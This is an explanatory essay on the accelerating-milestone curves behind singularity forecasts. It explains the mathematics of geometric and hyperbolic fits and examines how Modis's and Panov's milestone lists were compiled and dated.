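# Regular patterns in dated technological milestones and the choice of anchor events

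## Milestones, intervals and the curves fitted to them

A milestone list is a set of dated events that its compiler regards as the major transitions in the long history of life, humanity or technology. Physicists, historians and computer scientists have drawn up many such lists, and have repeatedly noticed that the gaps between events get shorter towards the present. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, listed nineteen transitions, from the origin of life to the information revolution. Here are the last seven, with the midpoint wherever Panov gives a range.

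| Milestone | Date | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | about 8500 BC | 5,000 |
| Cities, states and writing | about 3500 BC | 2,750 |
| Empires and the "axial" thinkers (Socrates, Buddha) | 750 BC | 1,250 |
| Start of the Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1,000 |
| Printing and early manufacture | 1500 | 330 |
| Steam and electricity | 1830 | 120 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | |

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) reproduces a Russian version of the list that adds the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, making the latest gap 41 years. The gaps run from millennia to centuries to decades, and each is shorter than the one before by a factor of between 1.25 and 3.

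If the intervals between milestones kept shrinking in this way, they would soon be years, then days, and all the remaining milestones would fall before a fixed date. Many authors have calculated such a date. In the simplest version, from Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), each interval is half the previous one and the series ends around 2040.

The pattern may come from history itself or from the way the list was compiled. If it comes from history, a curve fitted to past dates may give some information about the next one. But Schmidhuber raises the possibility that the pattern in his own list arises because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. In that case, compilers in any century would find much the same curve, and it would always end shortly after their own time.

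### Intervals, ages and anchors

A *milestone* is a dated event that a list-maker counts as a major transition. The *interval* is the time from one milestone to the next on the same list, and the *age* of a milestone is the time from it to a stated reference date, such as the present. The two are easy to confuse because both assign a number of years to one event. On Panov's list, the milestone of 1500 has an interval of 330 years, ending at the next milestone in 1830, and an age of 500 years, counted from the year 2000. Removing 1830 from the list would lengthen the interval to 450 years but leave the age unchanged.

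An *anchor event* is a milestone or reference date that fixes the start, end or a step of a series, so moving it changes the fit. In that example, 1830 is an anchor. The year an author takes as "the present" can also be one.

The *scale ratio*, written g, is the factor by which each interval is shorter than the one before it. A *geometric fit* assumes that g is constant. The *convergence date*, t*, is the finite date that the milestones approach as the intervals between them shrink. Many authors call it the singularity, a use of the word that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. According to a 1958 tribute by Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann thought that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human affairs. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, use the term for the point at which the speed of evolution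 would formally become infinite. "Convergence date" is the safer name because it doesn't suggest that anything in particular happens then.

### How shrinking intervals add up to a date

Suppose that milestones fall in the years 0, 800, 1200, 1400 and 1500 of some calendar. The intervals are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so g is 2. If the halving continues without end, the next intervals are 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on. Call their sum S. Doubling every term gives 100 + 50 + 25 + …, which is 100 + S. So 2S = 100 + S, and S is 100. Infinitely many further milestones would therefore fall within the century after 1500, with their dates converging on 1600.

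The same calculation works for any scale ratio g above 1. After an interval of length d, the time remaining until the limit is d/(g − 1). If the last interval was 100 years, a ratio of 3 leaves 50 years and a ratio of 1.5 leaves 200. If the ratio is exactly 1, the intervals never shrink and there is no limit. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) notes this exception when it defines g as one interval divided by the next. If the ratio is below 1, the intervals lengthen and the events spread out from a date in the past.

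Panov writes the whole series in one line:

t_n = t* − T/αⁿ

Here n is the number of the milestone, counting from zero, T is the time from the first milestone to t*, and α is the scale ratio, in Panov's notation. In the toy series T is 1600 and α is 2, so milestone number 3 falls in 1600 − 1600/8 = 1400.

Seven more milestones after 1500 bring the toy calendar to within ten months of 1600, and infinitely many still have to fit into the time left. No real history can fit them in, so anyone who takes such a fit seriously has to expect the pattern to break before t*. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, trace the infinity to the use of continuous time. With discrete time steps, their growth models grow explosively but give a finite number for every date. The infinity appears only when the steps shrink toward zero.

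Three dates are enough to fix t* for an exact geometric series, as *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions* points out. If the first interval is a and the second is b, the time remaining after the third milestone is b²/(a − b). For the toy series, this correctly gives 100²/(200 − 100), or 100 years. On real dates, the results are erratic. Panov's dates of 1500, 1830 and 1950 give a convergence date near 2019; AD 500, 1500 and 1830 give one near 1992; and 750 BC, AD 500 and 1500 give one around the year 5500. Authors therefore fit a curve to the whole list and let the irregularities average out, to the extent that they do.

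### From intervals to a rate

The other common description of the same acceleration uses a rate. Korotayev divides one by the interval to get milestones per year, and finds that this rate is close to C/(t* − t), where t is the date of the milestone and C is a constant. This curve is a hyperbola, and fitting one is called a *hyperbolic fit*.

The link to the scale ratio takes three steps. Let D be the time left before t* at some milestone. At the next milestone the time left is D/g. The interval between the two is the difference, D − D/g, or D(1 − 1/g), which means that each interval uses up a fixed share of the time left. The rate is one divided by that interval:

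rate = 1/[D(1 − 1/g)] = [g/(g − 1)]/(t* − t)

So C = g/(g − 1). A ratio of 2 gives C = 2, and a ratio of 3 gives C = 1.5. In the toy series, 400 years remain at the year 1200 and the next milestone comes 200 years later, so the rate is 1/200, or 2/400. Korotayev explains that a constant of 2 means about one milestone per millennium when 2,000 years remain, and one per century when 200 remain.

Conversely, if the rate at each milestone is C/(t* − t), with C above 1, then each interval is D/C, where D is the time left until t*, and the time left shrinks at every step by the same factor, C/(C − 1). Korotayev reports values of C of 2.054 for the list that Theodore Modis compiled and Ray Kurzweil popularised, and 1.886 for Panov's list. These correspond to scale ratios of about 1.95 and 2.13. For an exact series, the geometric and hyperbolic descriptions are equivalent, so they should count as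 one finding. When the dates are scattered, the two fits can still give different estimates. Panov fitted the time left and got a ratio of 2.67 and a convergence date near 2004, while Korotayev fitted the rate and got 2027 from nearly the same events.

The constant C also depends on which point in each interval the rate is assigned to. The derivation above uses the start, when the time left is longest. For a ratio of 2, using the middle instead gives C = 1.5, and using the end gives C = 1. An appendix to Korotayev replaces the separate steps with a smooth curve and gets C = 1/ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1.44 for a ratio of 2. In an exact series, these choices change C but not t*, so a C of "about 2" is not a deep constant of evolution.

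These rates each count a milestone as one unit, whether it is the origin of life or the telegraph. This is the *equal-importance assumption*, under which all milestones on a list matter equally and only their spacing is informative. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) makes the assumption explicit. It defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then treats all milestones as equally important. The complexity each milestone adds therefore equals a constant divided by the interval that follows it. Apart from that constant factor, Modis's complexity values are the same numbers that Korotayev plots as a rate of development.

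### Linear, semi-logarithmic and log-log plots

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, as from 100 to 200 to 300, while on a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios, as from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A semi-logarithmic plot has one axis of each kind, usually with time on the linear one. A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes. For milestone data, its horizontal axis shows an age or the time left before t*, because the logarithm of a calendar year has no useful meaning.

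Authors fit three kinds of growth curve to milestones. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in equal intervals of time. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity equals a constant divided by the time left before a fixed date. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, nearly exponential at first and then slowing towards a ceiling.

| Growth | Linear plot | Semi-logarithmic plot | Log-log plot, against time left |
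|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Steepens, but stays finite at every date | Straight line | Levels off near the reference date |
| Hyperbolic | Long flat stretch, then a wall at t* | Keeps steepening | Straight line |
| Logistic | S-shape | Straight at first, then bends over to the ceiling | Levels off near the reference date |

The toy series shows why the hyperbola is straight in the last column. Whenever the time left halves, from 1600 to 800 to 400, the rate doubles, from 1/800 to 1/400 to 1/200, and on logarithmic axes these halvings and doublings are equal steps. Korotayev uses this contrast to dispute Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration is exponential, since the rates curve upwards on a semi-logarithmic plot but lie along a straight line on a log-log one.

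Part of that disagreement comes from the choice of horizontal axis. Panov plots the logarithm of the time left against the milestone's number on the list, so a geometric series forms a straight line that drops by log g at each step. Modis also uses the milestone number instead of the date, because recent events crowd together in calendar time. Each step multiplies the rate by g and divides the time left by g, so a rate that grows exponentially with milestone number grows hyperbolically in years, and both descriptions of the same points can be correct.

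Modis's *logistic fit* starts from the formula M/(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))), where x is the milestone number, M the ceiling, x₀ the midpoint and α the steepness (unrelated to Panov's α). Modis fits the curve's rate of change, a bell shape that peaks at x₀, to the values obtained from the intervals. Well before the midpoint, a logistic curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential, so one can't tell from early milestones which is right. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), the two curves describe 27 milestones about equally well, except for the most recent point.

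The term *log-periodic* has two uses. For a list of dates, it refers to the same formula as a geometric series. Cash, Chaline and colleagues (2002), in *Développement humain et loi log-périodique*, call this series periodic because the events are evenly spaced in the logarithm of their distance from a critical date. In continuous data, the term means an oscillation that speeds up towards a critical date, with the spacing between peaks shrinking in a constant ratio. Sornette, in *Predictability of catastrophic events*, analyses data of this kind from the acoustic emissions of a pressure tank under load.

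### What R² measures

Most of these fits come with a number called R², which compares the fitted curve with a flat line drawn at the average of the data. Dividing the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the curve by the same sum for the flat line gives a ratio, and R² is one minus that ratio. A value of 1 means that the curve passes through every point, and a value of 0 means that it fits no better than the flat line. Modis reports 0.985 and interprets it as good accuracy. Korotayev reports 0.9989 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and interprets it as meaning that the curve accounts for 99.89% of all the variation in the rate.

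Such values are easier to reach than they seem. Sorting events by date guarantees a strong correlation between their rank and their date, so Cash and colleagues recalibrated their significance levels using sorted random dates. The wide range of the data also raises R². Rates on the Modis–Kurzweil list run from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a spread of about eight powers of ten. Power-law regressions normally use logarithms, and R² compares the fitted curve with a flat line, which fits such a wide spread so badly that almost any rising curve scores well. If the points were spread evenly over eight powers of ten and each missed the fitted line by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.98. With an error of that size, an interval predicted to last 45 years would actually last about 22 or 90.

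## How milestone lists are compiled

Most of the fits described so far use one of two lists, Modis's or Panov's. Both men are physicists who worked from other people's chronologies rather than dating the events themselves. They picked the events that seemed most important and settled on one date for each.

### Modis's thirteen sources

Modis compiled his first list of 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fitted the list, as he recounts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. So Modis looked for lists that other people had compiled, and ended up with thirteen data sets, the last of which was his own.

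| Data set | Entries | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" | 47 | Big Bang to the present |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | Big Bang to Columbus |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 16 | Oldest fossils to the present |
| University of Arizona website | 17 | Early seas to the present |
| Paul Boyer, biochemist | 25 | Big Bang to the end of humanity |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk, physicists | 23 | Big Bang to *Homo sapiens* |
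| Jean Heidmann's *Cosmic Odyssey* | 12 | Big Bang to Galileo |
| Symposium at the University of California | 18 | Formation of the Earth to humans |
| Phillip Tobias, anthropologist | 23 | Split from the orangutans to writing |
| David Nelson, biochemist | 22 | Formation of the Earth to modern humans |
| Göran Burenhult's *The First Humans* | 23 | Early primates to cave art |
| Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar's *From Lucy to Language* | 14 | Early hominids to *Homo sapiens* |
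| Modis | 25 | Big Bang to the Internet |

Modis reports 302 dates, but the article's tables, which are printed in full, have only 285 entries, two of them undated. The missing dates may come from further timelines, since Modis later mentioned fifteen.

Only Modis and the Nobel laureate Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Most of the others had narrower subjects, and the entries cluster in the periods those specialists covered. Tobias's chapter and Johanson and Edgar's book, both on human evolution, supply 18 of the 34 entries between 2.8 million and 1 million years ago.

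Sagan's calendar has a different problem. It compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents about 475 years. From the first dynasties onwards, Sagan put roughly one entry in each second. The last eleven entries are therefore 400 to 500 years apart and show no acceleration over nearly 5,000 years. Modis noticed this and suspected that Sagan was filling time slots instead of following the spacing of events.

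Modis found that only one of the twelve outside sources, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century, and Sagan put all of it into one entry at zero years ago. Modis gave this lack of recent milestones as a reason for adding his own list. In the printed tables, Modis supplied the dates for all entries after 1700 except three placed at the present. Four of these six entries come from his own list: the steam engine, modern physics, a group that includes DNA and the transistor, and the Internet. The other two come from Boyer's list, which Modis received without dates.

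*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) acknowledges that only twelve of the fifteen timelines were independent. Modis described his own timeline as "guesses" and thought the twelve had heavily biased both that timeline and the dates he gave to Boyer's events. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class.

### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Modis needed a single series, but the sources listed different events and often disagreed about the date of the same one, so he combined the entries by date. He plotted them all in a histogram, which counts how many dates fall into each interval of time. The intervals were logarithmic, growing from decades near the present to billions of years near the Big Bang. After trying several linear plots, Modis chose the widths so that each interval held one cluster of dates, a choice that itself affects how regular the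 spacing looks.

Modis used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He estimated each date's error from the spread of its cluster. Where a peak had only one entry, as in the last hundred years, he arbitrarily assigned it the average error of the others.

A reader can check the procedure on the canonical milestone that Modis calls "Emergence of Homo sapiens" and dates to 555,000 years ago. Five entries in the printed tables lie close to that date:

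- a stone-tool tradition (630,000)
- *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct human species (600,000)
- *Homo erectus*, another one (550,000)
- *Homo sapiens*, from Tobias (500,000)
- the discovery of fire, from Modis's own list (500,000)

The five events average 556,000 years ago, so the published date looks like their mean, although only one of them is the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. The next cluster has four entries, dated from 410,000 to 230,000 years ago, with an average of about 322,000. Two concern fire and two concern extinct human species. Modis named that milestone after the domestication of fire and dated it to 325,000 years ago, although his own date for fire was in the previous cluster.

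Modis added the names as labels after the averaging, and the fit does not use them. This is easy to forget when each point on a chart is labeled with a famous event.

### Kurzweil's charts

Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, printed four charts of accelerating milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One shows Modis's canonical milestones without the Big Bang, 27 in all. Another plots fifteen lists on the same axes to show that the acceleration doesn't depend on one person's selection. Modis says all four present the data behind the canonical milestones. Korotayev traced the canonical chart to a 2003 article by Modis, but found the source of the first chart "entirely obscure".

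The chart of fifteen lists is weaker support than it seems. Modis remarked that only twelve of fifteen timelines were independent, which probably applies to this chart, and most of the twelve stop well before the modern period. Kurzweil and Modis also drew opposite conclusions from the same events, with Kurzweil expecting runaway acceleration and Modis a slowdown.

### Panov's biospheric revolutions

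Panov's list has 19 or 20 entries, depending on whether it includes the collapse of the Communist bloc. He calls them "biospheric revolutions" and looks for points where one form of life or society gave way to another, often after a crisis. In his account, oxygen from cyanobacteria poisoned many of the earlier microbes about 1.5 billion years ago, and organisms that could use oxygen replaced them. Reptiles later took over the land from amphibians, and mammals took over from the dinosaurs. The list continues with stone tools, fire and burial, then farming, cities and the historical milestones from the axial age onwards.

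Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, compared the two bibliographies and found no source in common. Modis had used only works published in English. Of the 30 works that Panov cited, 18 were by Russian scientists, nine were Russian translations of Western works and three were in English. Neither man had known of the other's list, and Panov first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's article for the comparison because the English version added some entries from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also used.

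Independence requires more than separate bibliographies. Modis and Panov both relied on the standard divisions of geology and prehistory, such as the Cambrian explosion and the end of the dinosaurs, and a textbook in either language would have suggested many of the same events. Even so, the lists differ a good deal. Korotayev finds only one milestone with roughly the same name and date on both, the origin of life 4 billion years ago. He calls the correlation "really weak" between about 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. Here they are, paired by nearest date.

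| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs, 210 million | Reptiles lead on land, 235 million |
| First flowering plants, 139 million | |
| First primates, mass extinction, 54.6 million | Dinosaurs die out, 66 million |
| First hominids, 28.5 million | Many new kinds of ape, 22.5 million |
| First orangutans, 16.5 million | |
| Humans and chimpanzees diverge, 5.1 million | First primitive humans, 4.4 million |
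| First stone tools, 2.2 million | First stone tools, 1.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 555,000 | Fire, 650,000 |
| Fire, 325,000 | Symmetrical stone tools, 400,000 |
| Types of human DNA diverge, 200,000 | |

The two lists agree more closely on dates than on events. Each of Panov's seven dates is within about 30% of one of Modis's, and the average difference is about 20%. But Modis's milestones are so dense in this stretch that a date picked at random on a logarithmic scale would miss the nearest one by only about 25% on average. The close dates are therefore weak evidence that the two lists reflect the same underlying series.

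### What every compiler has to decide

A compiler first needs a rule for what counts as a milestone. Panov counts an event when the leading organisms or societies change. In 2025 Modis called a milestone "major" if it appeared at least twice in a new collection of 128 entries. The collection combined Sagan's list, Boyer's list, and one by Modis and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. It also included a list of 25 events from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. Modis also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. In the end four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions to a list that Modis had shown them.

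Under this rule, an event could count as major by appearing on Modis's own list and on the ChatGPT list that Modis had edited. Even without the edits, the ChatGPT list would be doubtful evidence, because ChatGPT's training text very probably included earlier lists of the same kind.

Compilers must next decide whether to count neighbouring events as one milestone or several. Modis listed agriculture and the first cities separately in 2012 but merged them in 2025. His treatment of social media also changed. In the 2012 chapter, he recalled being told that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and doubted that Thomas Edison or people a thousand years from now would agree. By 2025, he had grouped social media with artificial intelligence and big data in a single milestone dated to 2023.

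Drawn-out processes also need a single date. The 2025 rule dates an event to when society began to feel its impact significantly, rather than to the first documented case, so artificial intelligence is placed in 2023 instead of the 1950s. Panov often gives a range, and Korotayev takes the midpoint, so 25 to 20 million years ago becomes 22.5 million. Modis's averages can produce oddly exact dates, such as 539 years ago for the Renaissance. Korotayev suspects that Modis compiled some of these figures before 2000 and forgot to update them. Averaging is a more likely explanation, because the entries near that date range from 400 years ago (Copernicus and Galileo) to 675 years ago (gunpowder).

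Finally, the compiler has to choose where the list starts and stops. Modis's 2002 list began with the Big Bang, and his 2025 list began with the domestication of fire. The end is harder to choose, because the last milestone completes the interval before it but has no interval after it. When Modis added artificial intelligence, this gave the Internet an interval of 28 years. Boyer had ended his list with two future events, the devastation of the environment by humans and the disappearance of humans, which Modis left out as "futuristic".

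### Are the milestones equally important?

The fits treat all these milestones as equal. Modis defends this by arguing, from the 80/20 rule, that the top fifth of milestones account for four-fifths of the complexity gained, so a short list misses little. He then argues that the top milestones are all so important that the differences between them are relatively small. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) adds that each event on the latest list reshaped human development, which makes the events "broadly comparable in civilizational weight".

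The second step is doubtful. In a lopsided distribution, the largest members usually differ more than the middling ones. The ten richest people in a country, for example, are further apart in wealth than ten people with average savings. Suppose that importance follows the 80/20 rule at every level. Then a fifth of the events on the list, or five or six out of 28, would account for four-fifths of the list's total importance, and they would be on average 16 times as important as the rest.

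The 2026 list places farming and the first cities 4,620 years before the wheel and writing, and the Internet and genome sequencing 28 years before artificial intelligence. If the earlier milestones in each pair are equally important, as Modis assumes, the Internet and genome sequencing added 165 times as much complexity as farming and cities did. His definition of importance allows this, because a smaller jump in complexity can matter as much as a larger one if its effect lasts longer. But he has no separate measurement of the complexity that either milestone added, so the figure of 165 is just one interval divided by the other.

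In the 2025 data, the milestone "Modern physics" is a cluster of 19 entries, including electricity, radio, cars, aeroplanes, Einstein and the First World War. Their average date is 104 years before 2000, or 1896, which is 18 years before the war began. Modis acknowledges that averaging misplaces some events in this way. He also said in 2002 that when several events share a date, the milestone's importance is the sum of the events' importance. By that rule, "Modern physics" should outweigh the earliest burial of the dead, but each counts as one milestone.

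Splitting a grouped milestone can greatly change the graph. The 2026 list combines nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor into one milestone, dated 51 years before 2000 and 46 years before the Internet. The first nuclear reactor started up in 1942, Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, and Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. As separate milestones, they would be followed by gaps of 5, 6 and 42 years. By Modis's formula, the reactor and the transistor would then each have added about five times as much complexity as the Internet, and the graph would peak in the 1940s instead of the early twenty-first century.

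Modis might answer that the three events matter less separately than together. That is reasonable, but then the milestones are equally important only if the compiler has grouped the events correctly, and no independent measure of importance exists to check the grouping.

### How the dates move between versions

Disagreements over dates are partly about evidence and partly about how the milestones are defined. In the tables that Modis printed in 2002, dates for *Homo sapiens* range from 100,000 to 1.7 million years ago. Dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 (Burenhult) to 1.3 million years ago (Tobias). Heidmann dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, while other sources put it at 5,000 or 6,300, so they are almost certainly using different definitions of writing.

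The 2003 article dated agriculture to 19,200 years ago, which Korotayev treats as a misprint. He dates it to 11,000 years ago and assigns the earlier date to techniques for starting fire. But Modis printed 19,200 for agriculture again in 2012 and 2024, and the figure probably comes from Sagan's calendar, which has 19,000. Korotayev's correction only swaps two labels, so the intervals between milestones stay the same.

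The table compares the 2003 list, as Korotayev reproduces it, with the 2026 list. Dates are in years before 2000.

| Milestone | 2003 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 700,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 300,000 |
| Earliest burial of the dead | 105,700 | 100,000 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 40,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 (corrected) | 10,070 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 5,450 |
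| Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,437 | 2,536 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 1,415 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 487 |
| Steam engine | 225 | 200 |
| Modern physics | 100 | 97 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 51 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | 5 |

The first two milestones switch order between the 2003 and 2026 lists. In the 2003 list, *Homo sapiens* appears 230,000 years before the domestication of fire, while in the 2026 list fire comes first by 400,000 years. The 2026 list also drops techniques for starting fire and the divergence of human DNA types.

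Dates can differ even within a single paper. In 2025 Modis gave most milestones two dates, one averaged over all the entries in the cluster and one over the major entries only. *Homo sapiens* dates to 266,667 years ago by the first method and 300,000 by the second. Writing dates to 4,649 or 5,450 years ago, and the gap between writing and the age of Buddha is 2,171 or 2,914 years.

The 2026 list uses the dates for major milestones, and Modis reports a good fit, with an R² of 0.980. The reversal of fire and *Homo sapiens* barely affects the fit because Modis fits one divided by the interval after each milestone, which is tiny for early milestones. The interval is 400,000 years after fire and 28 years after the Internet, so the value for fire is about 14,000 times smaller. Moving fire by several hundred thousand years therefore changes a value that is already almost zero on the scale of the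 fit.

Modis sees this as a sign of robustness and notes that leaving out several early milestones would barely change the curve. For the same reason, a high R² is not evidence that the early dates are right, or even in the right order. Modis also says the forecasts depend heavily on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards. In the 2002 tables, the outside sources had supplied dates for only the first of these six.

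## Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic fits to the same events

Kurzweil, Korotayev and Modis started from nearly the same dates but described the acceleration as three different kinds of growth. Kurzweil calls it exponential. Korotayev fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve and, in 2002, placed its peak around 1990. These descriptions differ mostly because the three put different quantities on the horizontal axis. Korotayev and Modis expect a slowdown, while Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue, and this disagreement depends on one or two recent intervals.

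### Two curves against the milestone number

Under the equal-importance assumption, the complexity a milestone adds is a constant divided by the interval that follows. Modis pictures the milestones as rectangles of equal area, with the interval as the width and the added complexity as the height. In his 2002 tables the constant is about 1 when intervals are in years, so an added complexity of 0.02 means an interval of about 50 years.

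The 28 canonical milestones gave 27 such values. Modis plotted them against the milestone number, x, and fitted two curves:

exponential: e^(0.7554x − 23.749)

logistic: Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))], with α = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and x₀ = 27.89

The second formula is the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve. On the exponential, the complexity added grows by a factor of e^0.7554 from one milestone to the next, so the scale ratio is about 2.13. On the logistic curve, the ratio starts at about 2.17, falls to 1 around the midpoint and then drops below 1, so the intervals between milestones lengthen again.

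Modis compared the fits by chi-square, which is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve, with each distance first divided by that point's estimated error. If the curve and the error estimates are correct, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. The exponential fit had a chi-square of 28.3 with 25 degrees of freedom, and the logistic fit had 20.2 with 24. Modis converted these values into confidence levels of 30% and 70%. Each level is the chance of a misfit at least this large if the curve were true, rather than the chance that the curve is true, and both fits are acceptable.

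A more direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly. The exponential is a limiting case of the logistic's bell curve, with the midpoint moved far into the future, so the logistic has one extra constant. Adding that constant lowers chi-square by 8.1. If the exponential were right, chance alone would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. But this calculation depends on the error estimates, and Modis's are arbitrary for the most recent milestones, where the two curves separate. He also warned that chi-square leaves out disagreements over dates and the error in treating all milestones as equal.

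Modis's other reasons didn't depend on the quality of the fit. If the exponential held, the next intervals between milestones would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years. People alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place", which Modis thought contrary to common sense. He also argued that complexity breeds more complexity but can't do so without limit, and growth that multiplies under a limit is the usual explanation for a logistic curve. For the limit, he relied on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of a "complexity catastrophe", in which a network with too many connections loses its ability to adapt.

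The common-sense argument shows that the exponential has to fail eventually, but the rate could then level off instead of following a bell curve.

Modis had one outside check on his fit, a list of 13 transitions by Richard Coren that a reviewer pointed out to him. A logistic curve fitted that list well, with a midpoint around 1860. Modis thought this remarkably close to his own midpoint of 1990 for such a short list, although he called the agreement fortuitous and reported that other short lists generally agreed much less well. The 130-year difference is tiny relative to the age of the Universe, but it is several times longer than the interval someone forecasting the next milestone would be trying to predict.

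### What the milestone number hides

Modis's exponential can be extended to any milestone number, but the predicted intervals after the Internet milestone in 1995 add up to only about 25 years, so the curve converges at about 2020. The exponential in milestone number is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time, of the same kind that Korotayev later fitted.

The numbering also gives every interval the same width, so the 5.5 billion years from the Big Bang to the Milky Way take up as much of the axis as the 45 years from the transistor to the Internet.

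The fitted numbers also depend on how the list was compiled. If a compiler splits one milestone in two, the number of every later milestone rises by one. Doubling the length of Modis's list by adding a suitably spaced event in every gap would lower the scale ratio from 2.13 to its square root, about 1.46, with no change in history or in the convergence date. The slope of 0.7554 per milestone therefore partly reflects how finely Modis divided up the past.

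The logistic curve also looks different in calendar time. Its intervals between milestones after 1995 are 38, 45, 69, 124, 245 and 508 years, and they keep roughly doubling after that. The rate of milestones rises almost as a hyperbola, rounds off at its peak, then falls as a mirror image of its rise. Modis concluded from this symmetry that the Universe, which is 15 billion years old on his list, has about another 15 billion years left.

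The predicted dates also depend on the year from which they are counted. In 2002 Modis counted from 2000 and expected the next milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. In 2024 he counted from the last milestone, in 1995, and the same curve gave 2033, 2078 and 2146.

### Panov's transformation and Korotayev's hyperbola

Kurzweil's charts have the time to the next event on the vertical axis, so the points run downwards. Panov plotted the rate instead, so an interval of 45 years becomes 0.022 milestones per year and the points run upwards. On a logarithmic axis, plotting the rate turns the chart upside down, because the logarithm of 1/45 is minus the logarithm of 45. This adds no information but makes the shape easier to recognise. Panov presented rate charts at a Moscow astronomy seminar in November 2003.

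Korotayev fitted both lists the same way. For each trial convergence date, he measured the time x from each milestone to that date and fitted the rate to C/x^β. He then chose the date that gave the smallest squared errors. He let β take any value, but the curve is a simple hyperbola only when β is near 1.

| List | C | β | Convergence date | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
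| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev rounded both exponents to 1, which gives 2.054/(2029 − t) for the first list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for the second. The corresponding scale ratios are about 1.95 and 2.13. He had expected some resemblance between the two but was astonished by how close it was.

Rounding the exponent from 1.01 to 1 affects the result for Panov's list more than it seems to, because the time left runs from 4 billion years down to 77 years, and over that range even 0.01 makes a difference. With the exponent kept at 1.01, the scale ratio is about 2.95 at the origin of life, 2.56 a million years ago and 2.24 in 1950. Two of these three values are closer to Panov's own estimate of 2.67 than to the 2.13 obtained by rounding. Bellina and colleagues refitted the list with the exponent held at exactly 1 and found a slope of 0.608, which corresponds to a constant of 1.64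 and a ratio of 2.55. About 2.5 is therefore a better figure for Panov's list, and the two lists are less alike than Korotayev's rounded equations suggest. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the refit gives a ratio of 2.05, close to Korotayev's.

The convergence dates also varied. Bellina and colleagues got 2058, give or take 18 years, for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016, give or take 3, for Panov's. They made their line pass exactly through one recent rate on each list, so a single interval strongly influences the date. Modis had counted his ages back from 2000, but they counted from 2020, which put the milestone for DNA and the transistor in 1970. Correcting this changes their date for the Modis–Kurzweil list from 2058 to about 2038.

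### Korotayev's case against Kurzweil

The milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list accelerate too quickly to fit an exponential in calendar time. Their rate rose by a factor of 2.5 in the 314 years between the Renaissance and the steam engine, then by the same factor in the 125 years between the steam engine and modern physics. Under exponential growth, the second rise would also have taken 314 years.

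Korotayev makes the same point by comparing how the rate of milestones accelerates. On his hyperbola, doubling the rate quadruples how fast it increases, while on an exponential it only doubles it. He finds it odd that Kurzweil correctly draws a mathematical singularity, y = k/x, a few pages after the milestone charts in his book but doesn't connect the two.

Korotayev is right about calendar time, although Kurzweil's word still fits the points when the horizontal axis is the milestone number.

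### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

The formula 2.054/(2029 − t) gives an infinite rate of milestones in 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because of the history of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot reported in *Science* that population since AD 1 had followed a hyperbola, roughly 215 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. Population began to depart from that curve in the early 1970s, about half a century before it was supposed to become infinite, and its growth has slowed since. Korotayev expects milestones to depart from their curve in the same way and believes that their slowdown has already begun.

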